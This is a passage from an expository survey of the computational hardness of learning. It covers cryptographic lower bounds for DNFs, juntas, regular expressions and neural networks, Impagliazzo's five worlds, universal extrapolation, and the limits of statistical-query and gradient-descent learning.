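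For general n and q, the number of bands is polynomial in n, so intersections of polynomially many halfspaces are hard to learn if LWE is hard for polynomial-time algorithms. Linear programming learns a single halfspace efficiently, but no efficient learner is known even for the intersection of two halfspaces.

### Decision trees that read a few table entries

A junta is a rule that depends on only a few of its N input bits. If it depends on at most κ bits, a learner can try every set of κ bits in N^O(κ) time, which is polynomial if κ is constant. A decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves can compute any such rule.

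Vardi showed that juntas become hard to learn when κ grows slowly with N. His proof also uses Regev's encryption, but replaces the encrypted numbers with lookup tables. In the example, u₁ = 35, and its table lists the remainders of 35a for every a from 0 to 100. The table for u₂ = 66 does the same for 66a. The owner of the key reads entry 7 of the first table, which is 43, and entry 20 of the second, which is 7. These two values add up to 50, as before.

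Decryption now depends on w and only 2 of the 202 table entries. Like the repeated squares in Kearns and Valiant's proof, the tables contain only what an eavesdropper could already compute. A single table for both numbers would have 10,201 entries, and the owner would read only one of them. Decryption tolerates small errors, so the entries can also be rounded, which further reduces the number of bits it depends on.

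A table covering t numbers has q^t entries, so the length N of each input example grows much faster than any polynomial in n. A learner that runs in time polynomial in N may therefore take far longer than polynomial time in n, so it would not contradict the usual LWE assumption. Vardi instead assumes that LWE has no algorithm with running time 2^O(n^β), for some constant β between 1/2 and 1. If this holds for β = 2/3, no polynomial-time learner exists for juntas on about √(log N) (log log N)² bits.

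If LWE has no 2^o(n) algorithm, decision trees with N leaves cannot be learned in time N^o(log N/(log log N)²). The best known learner takes N^O(log N), so this assumption leaves little room for improvement. The 3SAT algorithms that refuted the ETH do not immediately refute the assumption, because translating LWE with n unknowns into 3SAT takes far more than n variables.

These results allow the proof to choose the distribution of inputs. Vardi leaves open whether they can be extended to uniformly random inputs.

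### Random formulas and short DNFs

Pitt and Valiant proved that short DNFs are hard to learn properly. In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) used random logical formulas instead of encryption to extend hardness to improper learners.

A K-SAT formula is like a 3SAT formula but with K items in each clause. A random formula with many clauses almost certainly has no solution. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that, for some function f that grows without limit, no polynomial-time algorithm recognizes every satisfiable K-SAT formula and also rejects nearly all random ones with n^f(K) clauses. The 3SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 are too slow to contradict this assumption.

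To turn the formula into a learning problem, we group its clauses into bundles of M and label each bundle 0. We then add random bundles labeled 1. If the formula has a solution, almost all of this data fits a simple rule that labels a bundle 1 if the solution makes some clause in it false, and 0 otherwise. The solution satisfies every clause in the original bundles, but probably not every clause in a random bundle. With K = 3 and M = 100, the rule mislabels a random bundle with probability (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 × 10^−6.

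If the formula is random, both kinds of bundle are random and the labels are coin flips, so no predictor does well. A learner for this kind of rule would therefore distinguish satisfiable formulas from random ones.

The rule can be written as a DNF with M terms, one for each clause in the bundle, because a clause is false when all its items are false. M only has to grow slightly faster than log n to make mistakes on random bundles rare enough. Therefore, DNFs with more than about log n terms are hard to learn.

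### Functions that read a few bits at a time

In 2000, Oded Goldreich proposed functions that are an even simpler source of hardness. Each output bit depends on only d input bits, where d is a constant. The positions of these input bits are random and public, and the same small function, called the predicate, computes each output bit from its d input bits.

For example, the predicate might compute the parity of its first two bits and the majority of the other three, then output the parity of the two results. Suppose the secret input is 10110 and an output depends on positions 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, in that order. The bits are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the parity and the majority are both 1 and the output is 0. The majority makes the equations nonlinear. If the predicate computed only a parity, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret.

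An attacker who sees enough outputs can always invert such a function. Tan and Vasudevan (2026) report in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* that about n^(⌊2d/3⌋/2) log n outputs are enough for any predicate, or n^1.5 log n when d = 5. The usual assumption therefore lets d depend on how many outputs are needed. Under this assumption, for every constant s there is a constant d and a predicate for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish n^s outputs from random bits with advantage greater than 1/3.

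Tan and Vasudevan connect this assumption to one-way functions. They pick two positions in the secret, a and b, and replace each occurrence of either one in the outputs' lists with a or b at random. If the secret has the same bit at both positions, the outputs still match the lists. If the bits differ, some outputs no longer match. An algorithm that can distinguish real outputs from random ones can detect these mismatches, which reveals whether the two bits are equal. Repeating this for other pairs recovers the secret. The attack needs more outputs than the distinguishing algorithm, by a factor of roughly n² if its advantage is constant, so functions that are one-way with many outputs are pseudorandom with fewer. Unlike earlier proofs, which required special predicates, this one works for any predicate.

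*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) turns a local function into a DNF. Each example encodes the d positions that an output reads, and its label is the output bit. Each position is encoded as a block of n bits, with a 0 at that position and 1s everywhere else, much like the encoding of vertices in the graph-colouring proof.

The DNF has one term for each pattern of d bits on which the predicate is 1. For the pattern 10000, for example, the term contains every position in the first block where the secret is 0, and every position in the other blocks where the secret is 1. The term is true only if each block's 0 is outside the positions the term contains for that block, which means the output is exactly 10000. The example predicate is 1 on 16 of its 32 patterns, so the DNF has 16 terms, however long the secret is.

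A learner that predicts new outputs would distinguish the function from a random one. If the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn DNFs whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly. This matches the known algorithms, which are efficient for any constant number of terms. These algorithms don't contradict the assumption because, for a fixed predicate, they need more examples than the function can provide while remaining pseudorandom.

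In *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025) extend this hardness to regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A DNF can be rewritten as a regular expression by turning each term into a pattern with a free choice at every position the term doesn't mention, so regular expressions are at least as hard to learn as DNFs. For example, on four-bit inputs, the DNF "(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₂ and x₄)" becomes 1(0|1)0(0|1) | (0|1)1(0|1)1, where a vertical bar means "or".

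Attias and colleagues used a separate construction to prove that regular expressions are hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Under an additional assumption about one-way functions, they also proved that regular expressions are hard to learn over arbitrary input distributions even with membership queries. Angluin's algorithm learns finite automata with these queries, but a deterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the equivalent regular expression.

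### Neural networks on Gaussian inputs

Researchers often study neural networks on Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve. Hardness results for such inputs are stronger because the distribution is fixed, so it can't be chosen to encode a hard problem.

Daniely and Vardi handle a fixed distribution by drawing inputs from it and checking whether each one encodes a list of positions. If it does, they replace it with the encoding of a random list whose output they know. This doesn't change the distribution, because the original list was random too. If an input doesn't encode a list, they give it a label that doesn't depend on the secret. They prove that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs if local pseudorandom generators exist.

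They also considered networks with one hidden layer of k ReLUs, for a constant k, on inputs constructed in the proof. If a particular predicate like the one above is secure, learning these networks takes at least n^(βk) time for some constant β > 0. Under a published conjecture about this predicate, β can be 1/21, so the exponent in the lower bound rises by one for every 21 ReLUs added.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses learning with rounding, a variant of LWE that rounds each right-hand side instead of adding a random error. Rounding makes the labels an exact function of the input, but still removes the low-order digits that would make the equations easy to solve. The paper's networks first round each Gaussian coordinate to a whole number modulo q. A ReLU network can't jump from one value to another, so these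 networks output 0 on inputs too close to a rounding boundary.

A single neuron can also be hard to learn if its activation function is periodic. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies labels of the form cos(2πγ w·x) plus a little noise, where w is a secret unit vector and γ is large. The cosine reveals roughly where γ w·x lies between two whole numbers but not which two, much as LWE reveals only a remainder. The paper proves that an efficient algorithm for learning this neuron on Gaussian inputs with polynomially small noise would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. The hardness depends on the noise, because when the noise is exponentially small, a classical method for finding short lattice vectors recovers w.

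A sum of many ReLUs can approximate a cosine over the relevant range. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs with polynomially small Gaussian noise, but they note that a single neuron of the usual kind can be learned in polynomial time.

In *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) removed the noise but kept the link to worst-case lattice problems. Qian used rounded linear equations to build a weak pseudorandom function, which has to look random only on random inputs. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute it. Such circuits can also compute Naor and Reingold's earlier functions, but a quantum computer could break those by factoring. Qian's function resists quantum algorithms if the lattice problems do, and its parameters don't depend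 on how many examples the attacker sees.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can also compute Qian's function on inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid. Such networks are therefore hard to learn even for a quantum computer with noiseless examples. The obstacle is computation, since exhaustive search can identify a secret of N numbers from about N examples. Qian checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

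The table compares these results. "Chosen by proof" means the proof picks a hard distribution. The fifth column gives the kind of algorithm each assumption rules out.

| Hard class | Inputs | Label noise | Assumed hard | Against algorithms taking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Uniform | Constant fraction wrong | LPN | Polynomial time | The assumption itself |
| Intersections of polynomially many halfspaces | Chosen by proof | None | LWE | Polynomial time | Klivans and Sherstov |
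| DNFs with more than about log n terms | Chosen by proof | None | Recognizing random K-SAT formulas | Polynomial time | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz |
| DNFs with any growing number of terms | Chosen by proof | None | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Polynomial time | Daniely and Vardi |
| Regular expressions | Uniform | None | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Polynomial time | Attias and colleagues |
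| Juntas and decision trees | Chosen by proof | None | LWE | 2^O(n^β) time, for some β between 1/2 and 1 | Vardi |
| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Polynomial time | Daniely and Vardi |
| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Gaussian | None | Learning with rounding | More than polynomial time for the strongest results | Chen and colleagues |
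| One cosine neuron | Gaussian | Polynomially small | Worst-case lattice problems | Polynomial quantum time | Song and colleagues |
| ReLU networks, one hidden layer | Gaussian | Polynomially small | Worst-case lattice problems | Polynomial quantum time | Li and colleagues |
| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Uniform on a grid | None | Worst-case lattice problems | Polynomial quantum time | Qian |

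When a learner must work for every distribution of inputs, hardness also extends to learners that predict only slightly better than guessing. Boosting combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one, so a weak learner that worked for every distribution could be turned into an accurate learner.

### Randomly perturbed networks

A network that decrypts messages or evaluates a local function has very special weights. Ordinary tasks might never require such a network, even if its inputs are Gaussian. If the networks that are hard to learn were rare exceptions, a small random change to their weights would usually make them easy to learn.

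The simplex method for linear programming behaves similarly. It takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that its expected running time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the problem's numbers. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the problem and then adds random noise to it.

*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) applies smoothed analysis to learning. An adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ is added to every weight and bias. The learner has to succeed only with high probability over this noise. The paper proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are still hard to learn on Gaussian inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Most networks close to the hard ones are therefore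 hard to learn too.

For networks with one hidden layer, the objection is partly right. Efficient algorithms can learn them on Gaussian inputs if the neurons' weight vectors point in sufficiently independent directions, which random noise tends to ensure. A network that imitates a cosine neuron fails this condition because its weight vectors all lie along one line, but adding noise to the weights can fix that. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved hardness for perturbed networks with one hidden layer, but only when the adversary also chooses the input distribution, which is then randomly perturbed too.

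In 2020, Daniely and Vardi tested the objection in another way, by drawing all the weights of a one-hidden-layer network at random from a natural distribution, such as a Gaussian. They showed that if random K-SAT formulas are hard to recognize, no efficient learner succeeds for most such weights and every input distribution. Their result relies on contrived inputs.

Random weights and Gaussian inputs are still poor models of trained networks and photographs. The smoothed results cover networks near one that an adversary chose, and adding random noise to such a network doesn't make it resemble one trained to recognize faces. But the results do rule out a simple explanation for the success of deep learning, that small random changes to the weights make every network with two hidden layers easy to learn on Gaussian inputs.

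## What becomes learnable if one-way functions do not exist

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule that a polynomial-size circuit computes. A partial converse also holds. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can learn almost any rule that an efficient random process picks, from examples that such a process generates.

### Five possible worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in which problems are hard. Theorists have not ruled out any of them.

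| World | What is true there | What a learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Find the simplest rule that fits any data |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Find the simplest rule for almost all data that efficient processes generate |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but no function is one-way | Predict almost all such data well, perhaps without finding the simplest rule |
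| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Not predict pseudorandom functions |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Not even predict some rules for which anyone can make correctly labelled examples, such as decryption |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is easy to check. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. In Minicrypt, Grouse can pick x, compute f(x) for a one-way function f, and ask Gauss for an input that gives f(x). In Cryptomania, Grouse and another pupil can talk in front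 of Gauss and agree on a problem that only the two of them can solve.

Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of these worlds because it has hard problems but no cryptography. However, the absence of one-way functions there makes learning easier.

### Predicting a known process

Without one-way functions, a method called universal extrapolation can predict the next output of any efficient random process from its earlier outputs. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) concluded in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that such extrapolation "is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

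Suppose first that we know the process. It is a program that turns a random string r into a sequence of outputs, and r includes any hidden state. To predict the next output, we pick a random r from all the strings that would have produced the outputs so far. We then run the program on this r and take its next output as our prediction. Given the outputs so far, the prediction has the same distribution as the true next output, because the true r is equally likely to be any of these strings.

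For example, let r have five bits. One bit decides whether a coin is fair or has two heads, and the other four decide how a fair coin would land on four tosses. After three heads, 18 strings are still possible. Two of them give a fair coin, and 16 give a two-headed coin, because the other four bits don't affect how a two-headed coin lands. A random choice from the 18 gives a two-headed coin with probability 16/18 and a fourth head with probability 17/18, as Bayes' rule requires. Picking r at random from the strings still possible therefore also samples the posterior of the hidden state.

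If no function is one-way, an efficient inverter can find a string r that fits the outputs. But it might return the same one every time, such as the string for a two-headed coin with four zeros. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby solved this problem in 1989 by adding random constraints. Each constraint requires the number of ones in a random subset of r's bits to be odd, or to be even, and rules out about half of the remaining strings. The constraints are easy to evaluate, so an efficient inverter exists for the constrained problem too. With 18 strings, about four constraints leave one, which is almost equally likely to be any of the 18. We don't know how many strings fit, so we start with many constraints and remove them until the inverter succeeds.

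If one-way functions did not exist, we could efficiently sample the posterior, with only a small error, for almost all observations from any given simulator.

### Predicting an unknown process

If we don't know the process, we can average over all processes, an idea that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. We treat a random string as a program followed by its random input, and run the program for at most t steps. This gives a universal process that we do know, so we can extrapolate it as before.

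Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the real data. A random string begins with this program with probability 2^−1000, so the universal process gives every data sequence at least 2^−1000 times its true probability. This factor doesn't depend on the sequence's length. A sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive outputs, so the universal process can't predict many of them much worse than the true process does. Over a million outputs, it loses at most 1,000 bits relative to the true process, an average of 0.001 bits per output. By a standard inequality, the probability it gives to any event at the next step is then off by less than 0.02 on average.

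Impagliazzo and Levin left the details for a later paper. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied full proofs and extended the method in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). They consider processes with a secret initial state of s bits that may change after every output. About s/(ε²δ) outputs are enough to predict to within ε at all but a fraction δ of positions. An earlier method by Naor and Rothblum needed about s/(ε⁴δ²) outputs and had to know the program. With ε and δ both 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the earlier method needs a million outputs per bit of the secret, compared with a thousand for the newer one.

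The method takes polynomial time for any fixed process, but the constant factor can be enormous. An inverter that works on almost all outputs of the universal process could still fail on the real data, which may make up only a 2^−1000 fraction of those outputs. Making failures rare enough to prevent this takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the program that generates the data.

A long random secret doesn't cause the same problem, because a short program can generate it by flipping coins. The running time depends exponentially on the secret's computational depth. A string has high computational depth if it has a short description but takes a very long time to compute from that description. Efficient processes almost never produce such strings.

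### Cryptography from hard learning problems

Labelled examples are also the output of a process, one that picks a rule f and then prints x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. A learner has to predict the next label. If one-way functions do not exist, universal extrapolation is possible, so some efficient learner can do this.

Blum, Furst and colleagues gave a more direct construction in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993). They assume that it is hard to predict labels noticeably better than chance when both the rule and the inputs are random. Their pseudorandom generator uses its seed to pick a rule and a list of inputs, then outputs the inputs followed by their labels. If picking a rule takes 128 bits and there are 200 inputs of 100 bits each, the seed is 20,128 bits long and the output is 20,200 bits long. A hybrid argument turns any test that distinguishes this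 output from random bits into a predictor for the label of a new input.

The generator is almost as simple as the rules it uses, so if random short DNFs are hard to learn, cryptography could run on very shallow circuits. Blum and colleagues also built a generator from learning parity with noise (LPN). Choosing which labels are wrong uses some of the seed, but at 10% noise this takes only about 0.47 random bits per label, while each label adds one bit to the output.

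### Learning tasks that stand or fall together

A learner that predicts slightly better than chance seems much weaker than one that handles noisy data from an unknown source. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that, on average over random targets, the two are equivalent. Either all of the following tasks have efficient algorithms, or none of them does:

- inverting every efficiently computable function on random inputs;
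- predicting random polynomial-size circuits slightly better than chance, with membership queries and uniformly random inputs;
- predicting labels from an unknown efficient process almost as well as the best possible function, even if no function fits them exactly (agnostic learning);
- generating new samples from an unknown efficient process;
- predicting a process whose hidden state changes.

The proof goes through cryptography. A learner that does the second task breaks every pseudorandom function, so no one-way functions exist, and universal extrapolation then solves the other tasks. (The exact statement allows for functions that are hard to invert at some input lengths but not at others.)

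Agnostic learning takes the extra step of extrapolating the label many times and predicting the most common result. This can be more accurate than predicting from a single sample. If a label is 1 with probability 2/3, a prediction sampled from the same distribution is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9, while always predicting 1 is right with probability 2/3.

These results explain why Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica". LPN, learning with errors and local pseudorandom generators would all be easy to break in Pessiland, but efficient proper learning might still be impossible. Pitt and Valiant's reduction turns average-case NP problems into proper learning problems where one efficient process generates both the rule and the inputs. If a proper learner worked for all such processes, it could solve every NP problem on average, and Pessiland would not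 exist.

### The shortest fast program for a string

One-way functions are also closely connected to data compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings don't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

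*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, for all sufficiently large n. The theorem holds for every polynomial t(n) that is at least (1 + ε)n for some constant ε > 0.

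To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. Anyone who can invert this function can compute K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter finds a program that prints z. The inverter may fail on rare outputs, but this affects few random n-bit strings z. The shortest program for any z is at most a few bits longer than z, so on a random input the function outputs z and that program's length with at least 1/(cn) times the probability that a uniform choice picks z, for some constant c.

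The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have short programs, since the generator and the seed describe them, while random strings usually don't. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would therefore break the generator. But an algorithm that is correct on most strings might be wrong on all the generator's outputs, because they are usually very rare. If a generator stretches 500 bits to 1,000, at most one 1,000-bit string in 2^500 is an output. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by using a generator that adds only O(log n) bits and whose outputs are spread widely among all strings, so an algorithm that makes few enough errors can't be wrong on most of them.

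It makes a large difference whether an algorithm may give wrong answers or must output "don't know" instead. For a random 3SAT formula with 1,000 clauses per variable, "unsatisfiable" is almost always the right answer, but no known efficient algorithm usually gives this answer and is never wrong. In *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, Liu and Pass (2023) studied a variant of K^t that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If this variant is mildly hard even for algorithms that may be wrong, one-way functions exist, at least for infinitely many input lengths. If it is mildly hard only for algorithms that must never be wrong, it follows only that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve every problem solvable in exponential time, a much weaker statement.

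A related problem, measuring the complexity of one string when the program that produces it can read another, might help to rule out Pessiland. *One-way Functions and a Conditional Variant of MKTP* (Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this problem is NP-complete under randomized reductions, and that one-way functions exist if it is hard on a large enough share of random instances. If a reduction could also turn typical instances of every NP problem into typical instances of this one, average-case hardness in NP would be enough for cryptography.

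### Learning every rule on every distribution

The learners described so far work for typical rules and data. PAC learning requires success for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, so it could be hard even if one-way functions don't exist. Blum and colleagues give the example of a DNF learner that always succeeds when n is even and fails on only a few scattered DNFs when n is odd. Those failures mean it isn't a PAC learner, but they are useless for cryptography because nobody knows how to find the hard DNFs.

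PAC learning might be hard even in Heuristica. Hirahara and Nanashima showed in 2022 that relativizing proofs, which still work if every algorithm can call the same extra subroutine, cannot establish that average-case algorithms for NP yield efficient PAC learners for polynomial-size circuits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) distinguishes five levels of learnability between Heuristica and Pessiland, and even the weakest level rules out one-way functions.

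Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, showed that the usual kinds of reduction are unlikely to prove that P ≠ NP alone implies improper PAC learning is hard. Suppose a reduction turns a logical formula into a program that generates labelled examples, and uses a learner's predictor to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The program maps a random string r to an input x and a label y. If no function is one-way, we can label a new input x without a learner, by finding an r for which the program generates x and using the label it gives. These labels are accurate enough for the reduction to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. This way of finding r works only for typical formulas, so the result is an algorithm that solves NP problems on average.

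For this reason, a reduction from an NP-complete problem that queries the learner in a constant number of rounds would show that average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions. This would be a major breakthrough because it would rule out Pessiland.

Simpler reductions would have a less plausible consequence. Pitt and Valiant's reduction turns a graph into a training set that some rule fits if and only if the graph is 3-colourable. If a reduction of this form proved that improper learning of circuits is NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all", and theorists believe that every extra alternation allows harder questions.

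Applebaum and colleagues did not prove that P ≠ NP is insufficient, and their results don't cover reductions that consult the learner in an unlimited number of rounds. Basing one-way functions on the hardness of PAC learning is also difficult, because each learner may fail on a different rule and distribution, and there may be no efficient way to generate data from those distributions.

### Learning to generate

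Some tasks require a learner to produce new examples instead of labelling existing ones. Xiao proved in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (2010) that if efficient algorithms could learn to imitate every efficient source, they could also learn to label. We treat each input and its label as one sample, and learn a program that generates such samples. The ability to learn every such program also lets us invert them, so we can find the label of a new input as in the argument by Applebaum and colleagues. The proof requires the inputs to come from an efficient source.

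For some classes, however, generating can be easier than predicting. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies learners that see random members of an unknown set and must output a program that generates nearly uniform members of it. An earlier method by Anindya De, Ilias Diakonikolas and Rocco Servedio needs an efficient learner for the mistake-bound model, in which an adversary chooses the order of examples. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis prove that if one-way functions exist, there is a class that has no such learner but for which learning to generate is easy.

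They use a modified version of Blum's tree, in which each example reveals the leaves to its right but none to its left. Generating new examples with label 1 is easy in Blum's original class, at least for a typical key. The learner stores the leftmost example it has seen, picks a random leaf to the right of it, computes the corresponding example, and tries again if the label is 0. After 99 random examples, this misses about 1% of the set on average.

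An accurate classifier is not always enough to generate examples. If only one string in 2^100 belongs to the set, a classifier that always answers "no" is almost perfect but provides no examples. Even with a classifier that is right on every string, finding a member by random guessing would take about 2^100 tries.

Kalavasis and colleagues also give an algorithm that shrinks a set that is too large:

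1. Find a rule in the class that accepts all the examples. The rule covers nearly all of the true set, but may accept far too much else.
2. Generate random strings that the rule accepts. If it accepts far too much, these strings are almost certainly outside the true set, so they can serve as negative examples.
3. Find a rule that fits both kinds of example, and keep only the strings that it and all the earlier rules accept. This at least halves the set.

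After at most n repetitions, the remaining set is larger than the true one by at most a polynomial factor, and a learner that uses only approximate averages can remove most of the excess. Step 2 requires an efficient way to generate strings that several rules all accept. If a certain kind of digital signature is secure, being able to generate strings for one rule at a time is not enough in general. Under this assumption, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that there is a class whose rules are easy to fit to data and easy to generate from once known, but no efficient algorithm can learn from examples to generate the strings they accept.

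## Unconditional limits on gradient descent and other restricted algorithms

Almost all the hardness results so far rest on an unproved assumption, because nobody knows how to prove that some problem in NP has no efficient algorithm. Theorists can prove hardness without such assumptions for algorithms that use the data in a restricted way. One important restriction is that an algorithm can access averages over the data but not individual examples. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, nearly fits this restriction, because each step adjusts the weights using an average over many examples.

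### Learning from averages

In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, a learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and asks for its average over random labelled examples. The reply may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Averaging φ over roughly 1/τ² examples is enough to answer a query, or roughly 10,000 examples for τ = 0.01.

Many learning algorithms need nothing more. For example, the elimination method for conjunctions can query how often each term is false while the label is 1, and remove the term if this happens noticeably often.

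A parity function labels an n-bit string +1 if the number of ones in a fixed subset of its positions is even, and −1 if it is odd. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all n-bit strings, so the average of their product over uniformly random inputs is 0. All 2^n parities are therefore uncorrelated with each other.

To see what a query can reveal about the target parity, we split it into two parts:

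φ(x, y) = a(x) + y b(x)

Here a(x) is the average of φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Only the average of y b(x), which is the correlation between b and the target, depends on the target; the average of a(x) does not. Because the 2^n parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes in a space of 2^n dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to the average of b(x)², which is at most 1.

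At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ with b. For every other parity, the average of a(x) is a valid reply, so if the learner always receives this reply, each query rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

With τ = 0.01, each query can rule out 10,000 parities. There are about a million parities on 20 bits, so ruling them all out takes about 105 queries. On 100 bits it takes about 10^26. If the target is a random 100-bit parity and a learner makes a billion queries, the chance that any of them needs a different reply is about one in 10^17.

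An improper learner does no better. A predictor that is right on 51% of inputs has a correlation of 0.02 with the target, and by the same sum of squares, no predictor can have this correlation with more than 2,500 parities.

The bound counts queries, so it holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time between them. Gaussian elimination learns parities from individual noiseless examples, so the bound doesn't show that they are hard to learn by other means. For noisy labels, the bound is part of the evidence for the LPN assumption.

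### What a gradient reveals about a parity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. Suppose that a network outputs p(x) and that training minimizes the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))², where h is the target parity. The gradient is then

average of p(x)∇p(x) − average of h(x)∇p(x)

where ∇p(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Only the second average depends on the target, and it is a list of correlations, one for each weight. For any one weight, the squares of these correlations over all 2^n possible targets add up to at most the average square of that weight's entry in ∇p(x). Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of targets shows that the variance of the gradient over a random choice of target is at most G²/2^n, where G² is a bound on the average squared length of ∇p(x).

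The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a typical length of at most G/2^(n/2). That is about G/33,000 for 30 bits and about 10^−15 G for 100 bits. The networks in their experiments stopped doing better than guessing at around 30 bits. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless it increases G enormously.

For inputs with a smooth distribution, Ohad Shamir had already proved a similar bound for periodic functions of a weighted sum, such as the cosine neurons discussed earlier. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the approach to classes of functions that are only almost pairwise independent. Its analysis covers Adam and other popular variants of gradient descent.

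A tiny variance alone doesn't prove that training fails, because an exact gradient could still reveal the target in its later decimal places. The theorem therefore allows every gradient to contain an error, which can be much smaller than a real computer's rounding error. The theorem covers gradients averaged over the whole input distribution, whereas practical training averages over small batches.

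### Batch size and precision

The limit disappears for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small batches, when the batches are small enough. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. They choose the network's initial weights so that training makes it carry out a given learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The initial weights don't depend on the target, and the method tolerates some noise in the gradients.

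They also proved a limit for large batches. If the gradients contain random noise of size σ, the trained network's error rate is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4)

where m is the batch size, C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, and J measures how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random. For random n-bit parities, C is 2^−n. Suppose that J/σ is 10. With 100-bit parities and unlimited batches, the network then beats guessing by at most 3 × 10^−7. But to guarantee even that its advantage is below 0.01, the batches must contain about 10^12 examples, so this theorem doesn't cover training with batches of ordinary size.

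Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, located the boundary more precisely. They consider gradients whose entries lie between −1 and 1, with a rounding error of about ρ, and batches of b examples:

- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from individual examples.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log n, SGD with polynomially many steps and weights is no more powerful than statistical queries.

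The first result holds because a learner that sees only batch averages can still recover individual examples. An average of zeros and ones over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so a precise enough average gives an exact count. The learner can count how many examples in a batch start with 0 and how many start with 1, then pick one of the two at random in proportion to the counts. It picks the second bit the same way from a new batch, counting only examples whose first bit matches the one it picked, and continues with later bits. Eventually a batch contains just one example that matches all the bits picked so far, and the averages reveal the rest of that example. Once the learner has enough examples, it can run Gaussian elimination on them.

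For batches of 512 examples, the first condition requires ρ to be below 1/4,096, which 32-bit arithmetic easily achieves. Rounding errors therefore don't explain why ordinary networks fail to learn large parities. The choice of initial weights matters more, because ordinary training starts from random weights, which don't make it imitate Gaussian elimination.

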